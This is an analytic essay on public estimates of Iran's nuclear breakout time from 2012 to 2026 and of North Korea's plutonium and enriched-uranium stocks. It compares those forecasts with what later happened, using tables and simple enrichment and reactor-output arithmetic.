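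In September 2012 Prime Minister Netanyahu drew Israel's red line across a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly. Israeli officials put the line at 240 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent. If they meant the mass of uranium hexafluoride, which is how such stocks are usually measured, 240 kg contained about 162 kg of uranium, including 32 kg of U-235. That is enough for one significant quantity, with some allowance for the U-235 a plant leaves in the tails.

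Iran kept making 20 percent uranium but stayed below the line by turning part of the gas into oxide for reactor fuel. In 2012 it had 91.4 kg of the gas in storage. The Institute's shortest estimates that year, 2 to 2.3 months, relied on gas Iran had already scheduled for conversion. A state can turn the oxide back into gas, but this takes time and inspectors may notice.

The red line limited only one input to breakout time. Iran kept installing first-generation centrifuges at both plants and began installing the more advanced IR-2m at Natanz. By October 2013 the Institute's estimate had dropped to between 1.0 and 1.6 months, although Iran had never crossed the line.

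Albright and Walrond (2013), in *Iran to Achieve Critical Nuclear Capability in Mid-2014*, expected that by mid-2014 Iran would be able to make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb from its safeguarded stocks without being detected. Iran Watch's *When Will Iran Run Out of Money?* gave the same date and called this "undetectable breakout", meaning that Iran would finish before inspectors or Western intelligence services could notice, leaving no warning time.

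Albright and Walrond's forecast was never tested, because they had assumed that Iran would keep adding centrifuges, and it stopped. In November 2013 Iran accepted an interim agreement, under which it stopped enriching uranium to 20 percent and began to dilute or convert its stock of that material. By mid-2014 the Institute's estimate of breakout time had risen to about two months.

### Estimates from October 2013 to May 2025

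The Institute produced most of the public breakout estimates, usually as a realistic minimum time to make 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium. IBTimes UK's *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month* reported the Institute's October 2013 estimate, which assumed that Iran would use its whole stock of 20 percent enriched uranium. In the same study, the Institute estimated one to two weeks for a secret plant with very good centrifuges. Albright and Burkhard (2021), in *Iran's Recent, Irreversible Nuclear Advances*, estimated a breakout time on the order of one month.

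American officials seldom say how much material they assume in their breakout estimates. The Congressional Research Service records estimates from the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026) cites a CNN report for Secretary of State Antony Blinken's July 2024 estimate.

| Date | Estimate by | Material for one weapon | Breakout time | Meaning of the figure |
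|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | The Institute, in IBTimes UK | 25 kg, weapon-grade | 1.0–1.6 months | Minimum, using all 20 percent uranium |
| Mid-2014 | The Institute, in Albright and Burkhard | 25 kg, weapon-grade | 1.9–2.2 months | Minimum under the interim agreement |
| January 2016 | US government | Not stated | 12 months | Under the 2015 limits, without the stored IR-2ms |
| February 2020 | Albright and Burkhard | 25 kg, weapon-grade | 3.8 months (3.1–4.6) | Realistic minimum |
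| September 2021 | Albright and Burkhard | 25 kg by the Institute's convention | About one month | Worst case |
| March 2022 | State Department official | Not stated | As little as one week | Minimum |
| September 2022 | Institute for Science and International Security | 60 percent uranium, used as it is | Zero | No further enrichment needed |
| September 2023 | The Institute, in Bernard | 25 kg by the Institute's convention | 12 days | Time to reach weapon-grade |
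| July 2024 | Blinken, in Brewer | Not stated | One or two weeks | Public statement of the likely time |
| May 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency | Not stated | Probably less than one week | Uranium for a first device |
| May 2025 | Lincy and Milhollin | 20 kg, weapon-grade | About a week for five weapons | Possible minimum, probably longer |

The Institute's figure rose from zero in 2022 to 12 days in 2023, even though Iran's stock was growing, because only the 2023 figure includes the time needed to enrich uranium to weapon-grade. The official estimate also appears to lengthen between 2022 and 2024, because the 2022 figure of "as little as one week" was a minimum, while Blinken's 2024 figure was what he considered probable.

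After 2022, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew more than ninefold, but the official breakout estimate fell only from a week to slightly less than a week. In November 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, judged that Iran had enough material for "more than a dozen nuclear weapons" if it enriched the material further.

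Some newspapers reported these figures as the time Iran needed to build a weapon. JNS's *Iran a Month Away From Creating a Nuclear Bomb* (2021) reported that Iran might be a month from its first nuclear weapon, but the Institute had given a month as the worst case for producing the uranium alone. The U.S. Institute of Peace described the same estimate correctly.

### From the American exit to 60 percent uranium

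President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the 2015 agreement. Iran first exceeded its limits more than a year later, and only slightly. On 1 July 2019 the IAEA reported that Iran had 205.0 kg of enriched uranium, against a cap of 202.8 kg. A week later it reported that Iran was enriching uranium to 4.5 percent, above the permitted 3.67 percent.

Exceeding the cap by 2.2 kg had almost no effect on breakout time. But by 19 February 2020 the stock was 1,020.9 kg, five times the cap, and Iran had added 648.6 kg in a single quarter. Breakout time had fallen from about a year to less than four months. This was the "creep-out" that Heinonen had warned about before the agreement was signed, although Iran was open about its steps and presented them as a response to the American withdrawal from the agreement.

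Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. By 30 August it had 10 kg of uranium enriched to nearly 60 percent, according to the Institute's count in JNS. This contained only about 6 kg of U-235, so most of the uranium for a first weapon would still have come from less enriched stocks. But the Institute's estimate of Iran's breakout time had already fallen to a month.

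Iran was cutting back the IAEA's monitoring at the same time. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report September 2021* (2021) described "a rapidly advancing program with waning oversight". Warning time therefore shrank, because breakout would take less time and inspectors might need longer to notice it.

### Whether threshold status protected Iran

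A government with a short breakout time can threaten to build a bomb if anyone attacks it. Scholars disagree about whether this threat works. In Brewer's summary of the debate, Fuhrmann and Tkach find that states with nuclear latency are less likely to become targets in a dispute, while Mehta and Whitlark argue that latency brings more preventive pressure. Volpe thinks threats work best for states with moderate capability, because a state with less can't make its threat believable and one with more can't convince others that it will hold back if they comply.

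Brewer tests these ideas on the case of Iran from October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel, to January 2025. He concludes that Iran's leaders saw the nuclear programme as an asset until about April 2024 and increasingly as a vulnerability after that. He also concludes that the programme eventually helped bring on an attack.

Iran had some early success in avoiding censure. In November 2023, immediately after the IAEA's Board of Governors met without censuring it, Iran returned to its earlier, faster rate of producing uranium enriched to 60 percent. It also went back to connecting its IR-6 centrifuges in a way that made enrichment to weapon-grade easier. The head of its atomic energy organisation said on television in January 2024 that Iran had already achieved deterrence without a weapon. The United States held off censuring Iran at two Board meetings, partly because American officials feared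 that Iran would respond by expanding the programme.

Between January and March 2024, Iran diluted a little of its 60 percent uranium. According to Brewer, this did not affect breakout time, but it was the first time Iran had reduced that stock, and Western governments had been privately warning Iran about the stock's growth. Breakout estimates alone would not have shown this concession.

On 13 April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel in retaliation for a strike on its consulate in Syria, then closed its nuclear sites to inspectors for a day. Brewer calls the closure risky because others could have mistaken it for the start of a breakout attempt. If breakout took one or two weeks, inspectors lost between a fourteenth and a seventh of that time. Iranian officials also began to threaten openly that Iran might build nuclear weapons. The officer in charge of defending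 the nuclear sites warned that Iran would rethink its nuclear doctrine if Israel attacked the sites.

Iran's position worsened over the rest of the year. Israel killed most of the leadership of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and in October it destroyed Iran's best air defences and equipment for making missile fuel. Brewer notes that Iranian threats to build the bomb became rarer in these months, when the danger of an attack was greatest. He infers that Iran's leaders had come to think the threats invited an attack.

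Iran quietly moved closer to a weapon. From about March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence detected Iranian scientists doing work that would be useful for weaponization. By July, American agencies had dropped from their public assessments the statement that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed for a testable device. In late 2024 or early 2025, Iran reportedly began to look at faster ways to build a crude device. According to Brewer, this expanded work became a key factor in Israel's decision to strike in June 2025.

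Iran's failure to deter Israel is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's account of when deterrence without a bomb succeeds. He requires that the state can make fissile material, that it has a great deal at stake, and that its programme is not unambiguously meant for weapons. Iran met all three conditions, though Brewer cautions about the third that a state so close to a weapon may look much the same to an enemy whether or not it has decided to build one. Brewer thinks Israel attacked because it doubted that Iran would carry out its threat, expected to detect any attempt in time, faced a weakened opponent, and had the American president's approval.

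Israel did not attack Iran's enrichment plants in October 2024, which could mean that the risk of an Iranian bomb did deter it. Brewer instead credits American pressure, and notes that Israel attacked the plants once a different administration stopped objecting. His explanation is plausible, but by June 2025 Iran was also weaker militarily and further along with weaponization, so the change of president can't be the only reason Israel attacked then. Brewer also acknowledges that he is inferring what Iran's leaders thought from open sources and interviews with foreign officials.

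His evidence that threshold status failed to protect Iran is strong, but the evidence that it invited the attack is weaker because so much else changed in the same months. A short breakout time cannot explain the timing of the attack, because official estimates had been about a week for three years. Netanyahu defended the operation with an estimate of the time to a weapon rather than a breakout time, saying that Iran might have produced a weapon in a year, or within a few months.

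### The strikes, the war and the surviving uranium

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. In twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Both governments argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon. The IAEA's Board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June, but the agency said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme (Murphy, 2026, *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*).

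A larger war began on 28 February 2026. American attacks focused on Iran's leaders, conventional forces and arms industry, while Israel also hit some nuclear targets, including a uranium-processing facility in late March. The fighting stalled after a truce on 7 April. In October the war still had no settlement, and Vice President JD Vance was demanding a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity.

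The American estimates from before and after these attacks are of the time Iran would need to produce a weapon. In April 2022 a State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that weaponization would take Iran about a year. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, said a weapon would take "several months" but did not explain his assumptions. Before June 2025 American agencies estimated that the whole process, including enrichment, would take three to six months. After the June strikes they raised the estimate to nine months to a year, and in May 2026, after two months of war, Ynet reported that it had not changed.

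The main reason is that the strikes did not destroy the stock of enriched uranium. The American agencies haven't published their calculation, but the formula for enrichment work shows how much breakout time depends on that stock. If Iran built a small secret plant with 200 IR-6 centrifuges, each doing 5.25 SWU a year, the plant's capacity would be 1,050 SWU a year. The table gives the time the plant would take, once running steadily, to make one significant quantity of 90 percent enriched uranium from each kind of starting uranium.

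| Starting material | Last known stock (kg of uranium) | Needed for one weapon (kg) | Work (SWU) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 percent | 440.9 | 49 | 62 | 3 weeks |
| Up to 20 percent | 184.1 | 130 | 510 | 6 months |
| Up to 5 percent | 6,024.4 | 530 | 1,540 | 18 months |
| Natural uranium | – | 6,100 | 5,360 | 5 years |

Iran could break out using its 60 percent enriched uranium and a plant small enough to hide, but if it had no enriched uranium, it would have to build a plant many times larger or wait for years. For this reason, Ynet's report suggests that setting the programme back significantly may require destroying or removing the stock.

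Iran needs about 49 kg of its 60 percent enriched uranium for a first weapon, so it could lose nearly nine-tenths of that stock before enrichment for the weapon took longer. The IAEA believes that about half of the stock, enough for four weapons, was in tunnels at Isfahan. Losing all of the 60 percent uranium would add about five months to enrichment if Iran could still use its 20 percent stock. The weapon itself might be delayed by less, depending on how long the other components take to make.

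Whether Iran can get at the uranium is less clear. Its foreign minister said in March 2026 that the material lay under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. According to Ynet's *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (2026), a report in Hebrew, American intelligence believes the store at Isfahan is still accessible. American officials have considered sending ground troops to seize it, since bombs probably can't reach the deepest tunnels.

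The estimate also stayed the same partly because American attacks did not prioritize nuclear sites, and after June 2025 few major ones remained that aircraft could readily and safely destroy. Losing a processing facility may also leave the estimate unchanged if other work would delay the weapon longer anyway.

The setback may be larger than the estimated nine months to a year. Albright argues that Israel's killing of leading nuclear scientists has made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb, because practical know-how was lost with them. Secretary of State Rubio argued that the loss of air defences leaves Iran less able to protect its sites during a rush to a weapon, which would not slow the work but would make it easier for others to stop. Experts quoted in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (August 2026) still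 thought that Iran might have enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for up to ten bombs after further processing.

### What the IAEA cannot verify

Iran also has an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. It declared the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. The agency stated in a confidential report of 13 November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material (reported in Cyprus Mail, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant*, 2026). Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in the tunnel network that the United States and Israel bombed.

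The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in that tunnel complex. If the plant is there and has working centrifuges, Iran may have the material and the means to enrich it in one place, and its breakout time could be weeks. If the plant is an empty hall, Iran would first have to install cascades and get them running. A breakout estimate depends on which is true, and no outside analyst can establish that from public information.

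Other evidence is limited. The US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enriching uranium, and Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said the same in April. A satellite picture taken on 30 January 2026, published with Murphy's article, shows a new roof over a destroyed building at Natanz. The roof could be ordinary repair, protection for a salvage operation, or something else, and it blocks the satellite view of any work underneath.

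The November report calls the lack of information about the enriched uranium "a matter of serious proliferation concern". It also proposes a gradual return of inspectors. Grossi encouraged Iran to take "incremental steps" to allow this, according to The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog increasingly concerned about Iran enrichment plant, report says*.

At the Board meeting that followed, the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded access to the bombed sites and said there was no technical obstacle to it. Grossi told the Board that without access the agency could not conclude that Iran had diverted none of its declared material. ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, an Iranian account, reports that Iran fears the United States would use inspectors' findings to choose new targets, and that it wants guarantees against further attacks first.

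Vesti Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran* reports a joint statement in which Russia, Iran and China made inspections conditional on an end to hostilities and to all threats of renewed force. But the unverified uranium is one of the main reasons for those threats, so each side is waiting for the other to act first. The IAEA's Board had already passed a resolution in 2026 reporting Iran to the UN Security Council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

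### Why Iran did not make a dash

More than 160 weeks passed between March 2022, when the State Department estimated a breakout time of as little as one week, and the strikes of June 2025. As far as outsiders know, Iran never tried to produce weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in that time. Inspectors did find very small amounts of uranium enriched to 84 percent in January 2023, which Brewer thinks probably resulted from the way Iran had connected its IR-6 centrifuges.

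American intelligence agencies gave the simplest explanation, that nobody had ordered a dash for a bomb. In 2025 they assessed that Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, had not reauthorized the weapons programme he suspended in 2003, though they thought pressure on him to do so was growing. This is direct evidence about the decision, but outsiders have to trust the agencies' sources.

Deterrence may explain why Iran's leaders never ordered a dash for a weapon. Brewer believes they doubted they could finish one in time, because Israel and the United States had proved able to detect secret work and were ready to attack. Outsiders would see only that the leaders had not decided to build a weapon, so an agency could be right about that even if deterrence was the reason.

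Sabotage explains less of Iran's restraint. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, and the explosion of April 2021 stopped work there for a time. But analysts base their estimates on the centrifuges that inspectors count and the uranium they produce, so the figures already include most of the damage. Sabotage therefore helps explain why breakout time did not fall sooner, but not why Iran held back in 2024, when the estimate was a week or two, unless its leaders feared more sabotage during a breakout attempt.

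The use of force explains what happened after June 2025, when Iran no longer had its known nuclear plants. Nobody had bombed the plants before then, so force could have had an effect only as a threat, which counts as deterrence.

The estimates may also have been too short. Iran's engineers knew how often their cascades failed and how long a changeover would take, and they may have told their leaders that a dash would take months. Brewer reports that some Iranian officials doubted whether they could turn their capabilities into a bomb quickly enough in a crisis.

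The estimates cannot be used to choose between these explanations, because breakout time is counted from an order to begin. If no order came, Iran would not have broken out whether the true figure was a week or six months. The same is true if Iran feared an attack, since even a week might have been too long under close surveillance. Evidence about what the leaders discussed could help distinguish the explanations, and Brewer's account of 2024 offers some. Officials made fewer public threats as the danger rose, which suggests that fear of attack influenced Iranian policy. However, they could have stopped making threats while still considering breakout.

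## Estimates of North Korea's capability and what followed

North Korea took plutonium from fuel that inspectors had been guarding, left the NPT, and exploded a nuclear device in October 2006, which Iran is not known to have done. Estimates of North Korea's weapon material can therefore be compared with later events. Most of these estimates are amounts of plutonium or numbers of weapons, and only a few are lengths of time.

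### How analysts estimate plutonium

When a reactor runs, some of the neutrons from fission enter U-238 atoms, which then turn into plutonium. The amount depends on how much heat the reactor has produced. In North Korea's type of reactor, which uses natural uranium fuel, each megawatt-day of heat (one megawatt for one day) comes with roughly a gram of plutonium. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, uses 0.9 grams:

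plutonium in kg per year = P × C × 365 × 0.0009

Here P is the reactor's heat output in megawatts, and C is the heat it produces in a year as a fraction of what it would produce at constant full power.

North Korea started its reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, in 1986. It calls this a 5-megawatt reactor, but that figure is for electricity. The Institute for Science and International Security (2014) puts the heat output at up to 25 megawatts on paper and somewhat less in practice. At 25 megawatts for 250 days,

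25 × 250 × 0.9 = 5,625 g, or about 5.6 kg

Albright notes that the 0.9 figure can vary by up to a tenth, so a realistic range for the reactor's output is 5 to 6 kg of plutonium a year. That is less than the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg, but analysts of North Korea often assume 4 to 5 kg per weapon. On that assumption, the reactor produces enough plutonium for about one weapon a year.

Satellite images can help establish C. Albright and Brannan (2006), in *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2006*, compare images of the reactor's cooling tower. Steam rose from the tower in January 2005, was absent in April and June, and had returned by September, so the reactor had stopped for some months, probably for refuelling. Steam shows that a reactor is running but is a poor guide to its power. Inspectors can learn much more by counting the fuel rods and measuring how long the fuel has been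 in use.

North Korea separates plutonium from its reactor's used fuel at a plant it calls the Radiochemical Laboratory. Albright estimated that the plant could process a full 48-tonne load of the reactor's fuel in as little as three and a half months. If that fuel held 25 kg of plutonium and the plant separated it at a steady rate, the first 8 kg would be ready after about five weeks. That period is the plutonium equivalent of breakout time for a state that already has used fuel and a working separation plant.

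### The undeclared plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. In May of that year it declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, all in 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods.

The IAEA's samples contradicted this. One of the isotopes in plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium in a trace of plutonium indicates when it was last purified. Traces from the laboratory's equipment pointed to separate rounds of work in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The mix of isotopes in the waste also differed from that in the declared plutonium, which implied that North Korea had processed other fuel too. North Korea replied that the waste had mixed with waste from a 1975 experiment. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought this explanation could account for a few discrepancies, but not the measurements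 from the equipment.

The samples were good evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but the IAEA couldn't tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The larger amount was possible only if North Korea had secretly removed much of the reactor's fuel, and it had an opportunity in 1989, when the reactor was shut down. Defense Secretary Les Aspin said publicly that the shutdown had lasted 100 days, though another US official later said it was closer to 70. From experience with similar British reactors, Albright judged that 70 days was enough to unload at least half of the fuel, or 25 to 50 tonnes. The isotopes in the samples implied about 0.285 kg of plutonium per tonne, so:

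25 × 0.285 ≈ 7 kg

50 × 0.285 ≈ 14 kg

The upper figure requires the reactor to have run at the equivalent of full power for 55 percent of its first years, a period when American officials believed it was running badly. The Nautilus Institute's *NDRC Nuclear Notebook* lists estimates of 6 to 8 kg from the State Department, 8 to 9 kg from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and up to 24 kg from some South Korean, Japanese and Russian analysts. The Wisconsin Project's *Pursuing the Bomb in North Korea* calculated that the reactor would have made about 40 kg in four years of normal operation. By Albright's formula, that would require 30 megawatts of heat continuously for four years, which is hard to believe of this reactor.

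In November 1993, American intelligence agencies estimated a "better than even" chance that North Korea already had one nuclear weapon, or perhaps two. *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher, 2019), whose author led the CIA's analysis of nuclear proliferation, recounts the dispute that followed. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, and three officials who had worked on the crisis later dismissed the estimate as "precision without accuracy".

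The second weapon was doubtful even on the CIA's own figures. Albright and Brannan assume that a first attempt would lose 20 percent of the 8 to 9 kg of plutonium, leaving 6.4 to 7.2 kg, which is enough for only one weapon at 4 to 5 kg each. The first weapon was also uncertain. The estimate assumed that North Korea had removed the fuel, separated the plutonium and built a device, but outsiders had physical evidence only that it had separated some plutonium.

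The IAEA tried to determine the amount by asking to inspect two sites at Yongbyon where satellite images suggested North Korea had hidden nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal in June, days before it was due to take effect.

### The freeze of 1994

The reactor's fuel offered another check, because if it had been there since 1986, North Korea could not have removed much in 1989. When North Korea prepared to refuel in the spring of 1994, the IAEA asked to take a few hundred rods from known positions and measure how long each had been in use. North Korea refused, then unloaded nearly all of the fuel in less than a month, using a machine that Western intelligence had not known about. Once the rods were in the storage pond, nobody could tell which part of the reactor each had come from. The 1989 estimate has not been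 tested in a comparable way since.

Estimates of what was now in the pond were firmer. Albright assumed that each tonne of fuel had produced about 600 megawatt-days of heat, so the plutonium came to roughly

48 × 600 × 0.9 ≈ 26,000 g, or 26 kg

His published figure was 25 kg, give or take 8. Defense Secretary William Perry said it was enough for four or five bombs.

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea stopped the reactor and the separation plant and left the fuel in the pond under IAEA monitoring. The United States agreed to arrange two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year in the meantime. North Korea would not have to account for its earlier plutonium until much of the reactor project was complete.

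The freeze lasted eight years and greatly reduced the plutonium North Korea could have made. Before the freeze, North Korea was also building two larger reactors of the same type as its original one. Albright projected that, if it finished them, the original reactor and the medium-sized one would together have produced about 445 kg of weapon-grade plutonium by the end of 2006. Albright and Brannan's estimate for the middle of that year was 43 to 61 kg. The projection was too high because North Korea never finished the medium-sized reactor. Hecker, a Stanford University nuclear scientist who visited the site several times, reported in *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010) that cranes were taking that reactor apart by 2010.

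With inspectors at Yongbyon, American intelligence turned to searching for secret plants elsewhere. In 1998 the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that an underground complex at Kumchang-ri was a copy of Yongbyon's plutonium facilities. The United States negotiated a visit, and in May 1999 its inspectors found no reactor or separation plant and concluded that the site was unsuitable for either. Froscher thinks the agency's conviction that North Korea would cheat on any agreement probably contributed to the mistake.

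### The stored fuel and the 2006 test

In October 2002 American diplomats accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret, and oil deliveries stopped soon after. North Korea announced on 12 December that it would restart Yongbyon. It cut the IAEA's seals on 22 December, expelled the inspectors by the end of the month, and withdrew from the NPT in January. Froscher writes that North Korea had finished separating the plutonium from the stored fuel by the end of June 2003.

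That is about six months after it cut the seals. Albright had estimated that the separation alone would take at least three and a half months. No other episode comes as close to an observed breakout, and his estimate was of the right order of magnitude. The comparison is loose, though, because Albright and Brannan point out that nobody has independently verified North Korea's statement that it processed all the fuel, and they date the work to 2003 and 2004. North Korea also announced what it was doing, so detection took no time, and other governments had months of warning but did not stop it.

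A month before the seals were cut, the CIA told Congress in an unclassified estimate (published by the Federation of American Scientists) that it expected the stored fuel to supply "several more weapons" and the restarted reactor to make about 6 kg of plutonium a year. Albright and Brannan later estimated 20 to 28 kg from the fuel and 5 to 7 kg a year from the reactor. Their figures agree with the CIA's but don't fully confirm them, because both use the same method of calculation. North Korean officials provided more direct evidence in January 2004, when they showed Hecker a sample of plutonium metal that they said came from the stored fuel.

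By June 2006, Albright and Brannan estimated the separated plutonium as follows.

| Source of the plutonium | Separated (kg) | Weapons, at 4–5 kg each |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel possibly removed by 1990 | 0–10 | 0–2 |
| Fuel removed in 1994 | 20–28 | 4–7 |
| Fuel probably removed in 2005 | 0–15 | 0–3 |
| Total | 20–53 | 4–13 |

The estimate for the fuel removed in 1994, which inspectors had counted and watched for eight years, has by far the narrowest range relative to its size. The ranges for the other two sources start at zero because nobody outside North Korea could confirm that it had separated a substantial amount of plutonium from either.

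North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. Two hours earlier, it had told China to expect an explosion of about four kilotons, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Details Emerge on NK Nuclear Program*. The US director of national intelligence estimated the yield at less than one kiloton. Radioactive debris in air samples collected two days after the test confirmed that the explosion was nuclear. The Nautilus Institute's *Technical Analysis of the DPRK Nuclear Test* concludes that the device almost certainly used plutonium.

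The test therefore proved that North Korea had enough plutonium for at least one device, but not whether it had enough for four weapons or thirteen. The following month, in the Nautilus Institute's *Report on North Korean Nuclear Program*, Hecker estimated that North Korea had separated 40 to 50 kg before the test, enough for six to eight bombs. This estimate is near the top of Albright and Brannan's range.

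The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Calls N. Korea Nuclear Capable* reported that in August 2003 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had produced one or two simple weapons and had "validated the designs" without a nuclear explosion. Ten years earlier, the agencies had said only that such weapons were more likely than not to exist. The first device North Korea is known to have exploded later produced less than a quarter of the yield it had announced to China. The low yield casts doubt on the CIA's claim about the designs but doesn't refute it, because the device may have used a different design. The Arms Control Association's *A Technical Analysis* suggests that North Korea might have been trying a lower-yield design than many commentators assumed. North Korea has carried out five more tests since.

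### The uranium estimate of 2002

In the same document, the CIA gave a much less certain estimate about uranium. It wrote that North Korea had begun a centrifuge programme about two years earlier, had sought centrifuge materials in large quantities in 2001, and was building a plant. It said the plant could supply enough weapon-grade uranium for two or more weapons a year when fully operational, which "could be as soon as mid-decade".

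That wording covered a wide range of opinion. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Beyond the Agreed Framework* cites reports that officials expected production to begin between early 2004 and early 2006, at up to 100 kg a year, enough for six bombs. The evidence was mostly about purchases, and a state that has bought parts for thousands of centrifuges may take years to make them work together, or may fail.

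The agencies later became less sure. In February 2007 Joseph DeTrani, the intelligence official responsible for North Korea, told a Senate committee that the agencies still had high confidence that the purchases had taken place, but only moderate confidence that the programme was continuing. North Korea denied having such a programme, and its officials and scientists repeated the denial on each of Hecker's first six trips there.

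On his next trip, on 12 November 2010, they took him to a hall at Yongbyon with what he was told were 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades. He had expected a few small cascades at most. The chief engineer gave the capacity as 8,000 SWU a year, or 4 SWU per machine, which is close to estimates for Iran's IR-2m. Hecker calculated that the plant could make up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium a year if North Korea rearranged the cascades. The formula for enrichment work gives nearly the same result. A kilogram of uranium at 90 percent takes about 193 SWU when starting from natural uranium, and

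8,000 / 193 ≈ 41 kg a year

At 20 kg per weapon, this output would be enough for two weapons a year, which matches the CIA's 2002 figure. Using the IAEA's significant quantity instead, it would be enough for one and a half weapons a year.

But the hall was not the plant the CIA had described. Hecker had been in the same building in February 2008, when it was a workshop for reactor fuel, and the engineers told him they had started the conversion in April 2009. The CIA's estimate of capacity was therefore about right, but North Korea started converting the building more than six years after the estimate and revealed the plant some five years late. Public evidence still does not show whether an earlier plant existed elsewhere, though Hecker suspected that one might have. He thought North Korea had probably started on enrichment decades earlier, and noted that Iran took about 20 years to get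 cascades of that size running. Albright and Brannan (2011), in *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program*, likewise observed that, if the engineers' statements were accurate, North Korea had done better than Iran in less time.

Hecker could not confirm that the centrifuges were running, or that they were making only reactor fuel, as his hosts claimed. No foreign government or analyst is publicly known to have detected the hall before his visit, although it stood in the middle of Yongbyon, which satellites had photographed for decades. American intelligence apparently missed the hall, and had earlier reported a secret plant at Kumchang-ri that did not exist.

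An estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security (2012) for the end of 2011 shows the difference between the two materials. The institute estimated that North Korea had enough plutonium for 6 to 18 weapons, with a midpoint of 12, while its lower bound for weapon-grade uranium was zero. Its central estimates for the two materials combined ranged from 12 to 23 weapons, depending on its assumptions about uranium.

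### Reports from 2025 and 2026

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since April 2009, when the government expelled them again after a brief return. The agency now works from satellite images, published photographs and other open sources.

The old method still applies to plutonium. The IAEA believes that North Korea shut down the 5-megawatt reactor for refuelling in August 2024 and restarted it that October. *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025), from the Institute for Science and International Security, shows hot water leaving the cooling system and steam rising from the turbine building in December 2025. In November 2026 the IAEA judged that the reactor was probably still running on the same fuel. If the reactor made 5 to 6 kg of plutonium a year for the 25 months after it restarted, the fuel now holds 10 to 12 kg, still unseparated. UN News (2025)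 reported that North Korea had probably resumed separating plutonium from earlier fuel.

A light-water reactor at Yongbyon may be a newer and larger source of weapon-grade material. Head Topics' *IAEA reports North Korea expands Yongbyon uranium enrichment plant* (2026) describes it as running since April 2026. The Institute has estimated that it could produce about 20 kg a year, at least three times as much as the older reactor. But North Korea may run it for electricity, as it has always said it would.

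Most of the expansion is in uranium enrichment:

- In 2025 South Korea's unification minister said that North Korea was operating four enrichment plants every day, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).
- In January 2026 North Korea apparently started up an annex to its enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. The Star's *New nuclear facilities emerge* (2026) reports this from an IAEA document of August.
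- The same document describes a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades. The IAEA recognised the building by comparing it with state media photographs of a visit in June, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026).
- Between mid-September and late October 2026 North Korea put up a further extension to the original Yongbyon plant. Zwirko (2026), in *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*, notes that independent analysts had reported the work in September, two months before the IAEA's director general did.

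The number of weapons that the 28 cascades could supply is uncertain, because the photographs don't establish the output of each machine, whether North Korea has filled the building, or how enriched the product is. If each cascade were like those that Hecker saw, with about 333 centrifuges doing 4 SWU a year each, the plant could do some 37,000 SWU a year. Starting from natural uranium, that would yield seven significant quantities a year. If the cascades were half the size, or half of them were missing, it would yield three or four. The plutonium calculation has similar gaps, but the reactor's known size sets an upper limit.

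Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in April 2026 that North Korea's arsenal "is estimated at a few dozen warheads" (Euronews, 2026). Such an estimate depends on assumptions about unseen uranium plants, and no inspector has checked it.

### Why the forecasts of timing are harder to judge

Estimates of North Korea's plutonium were reasonably accurate where outsiders could check the reactor or the fuel, but forecasts that included a date were less accurate.

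| Forecast | Expected | Later observed |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies, July 1991 | A plutonium device in two to five years | First test in October 2006 |
| CIA Director Robert Gates, February 1992 | A weapon in a few months to a couple of years | First test in October 2006 |
| Albright, 1994 | Medium-sized reactor running from 1997 | Never finished |
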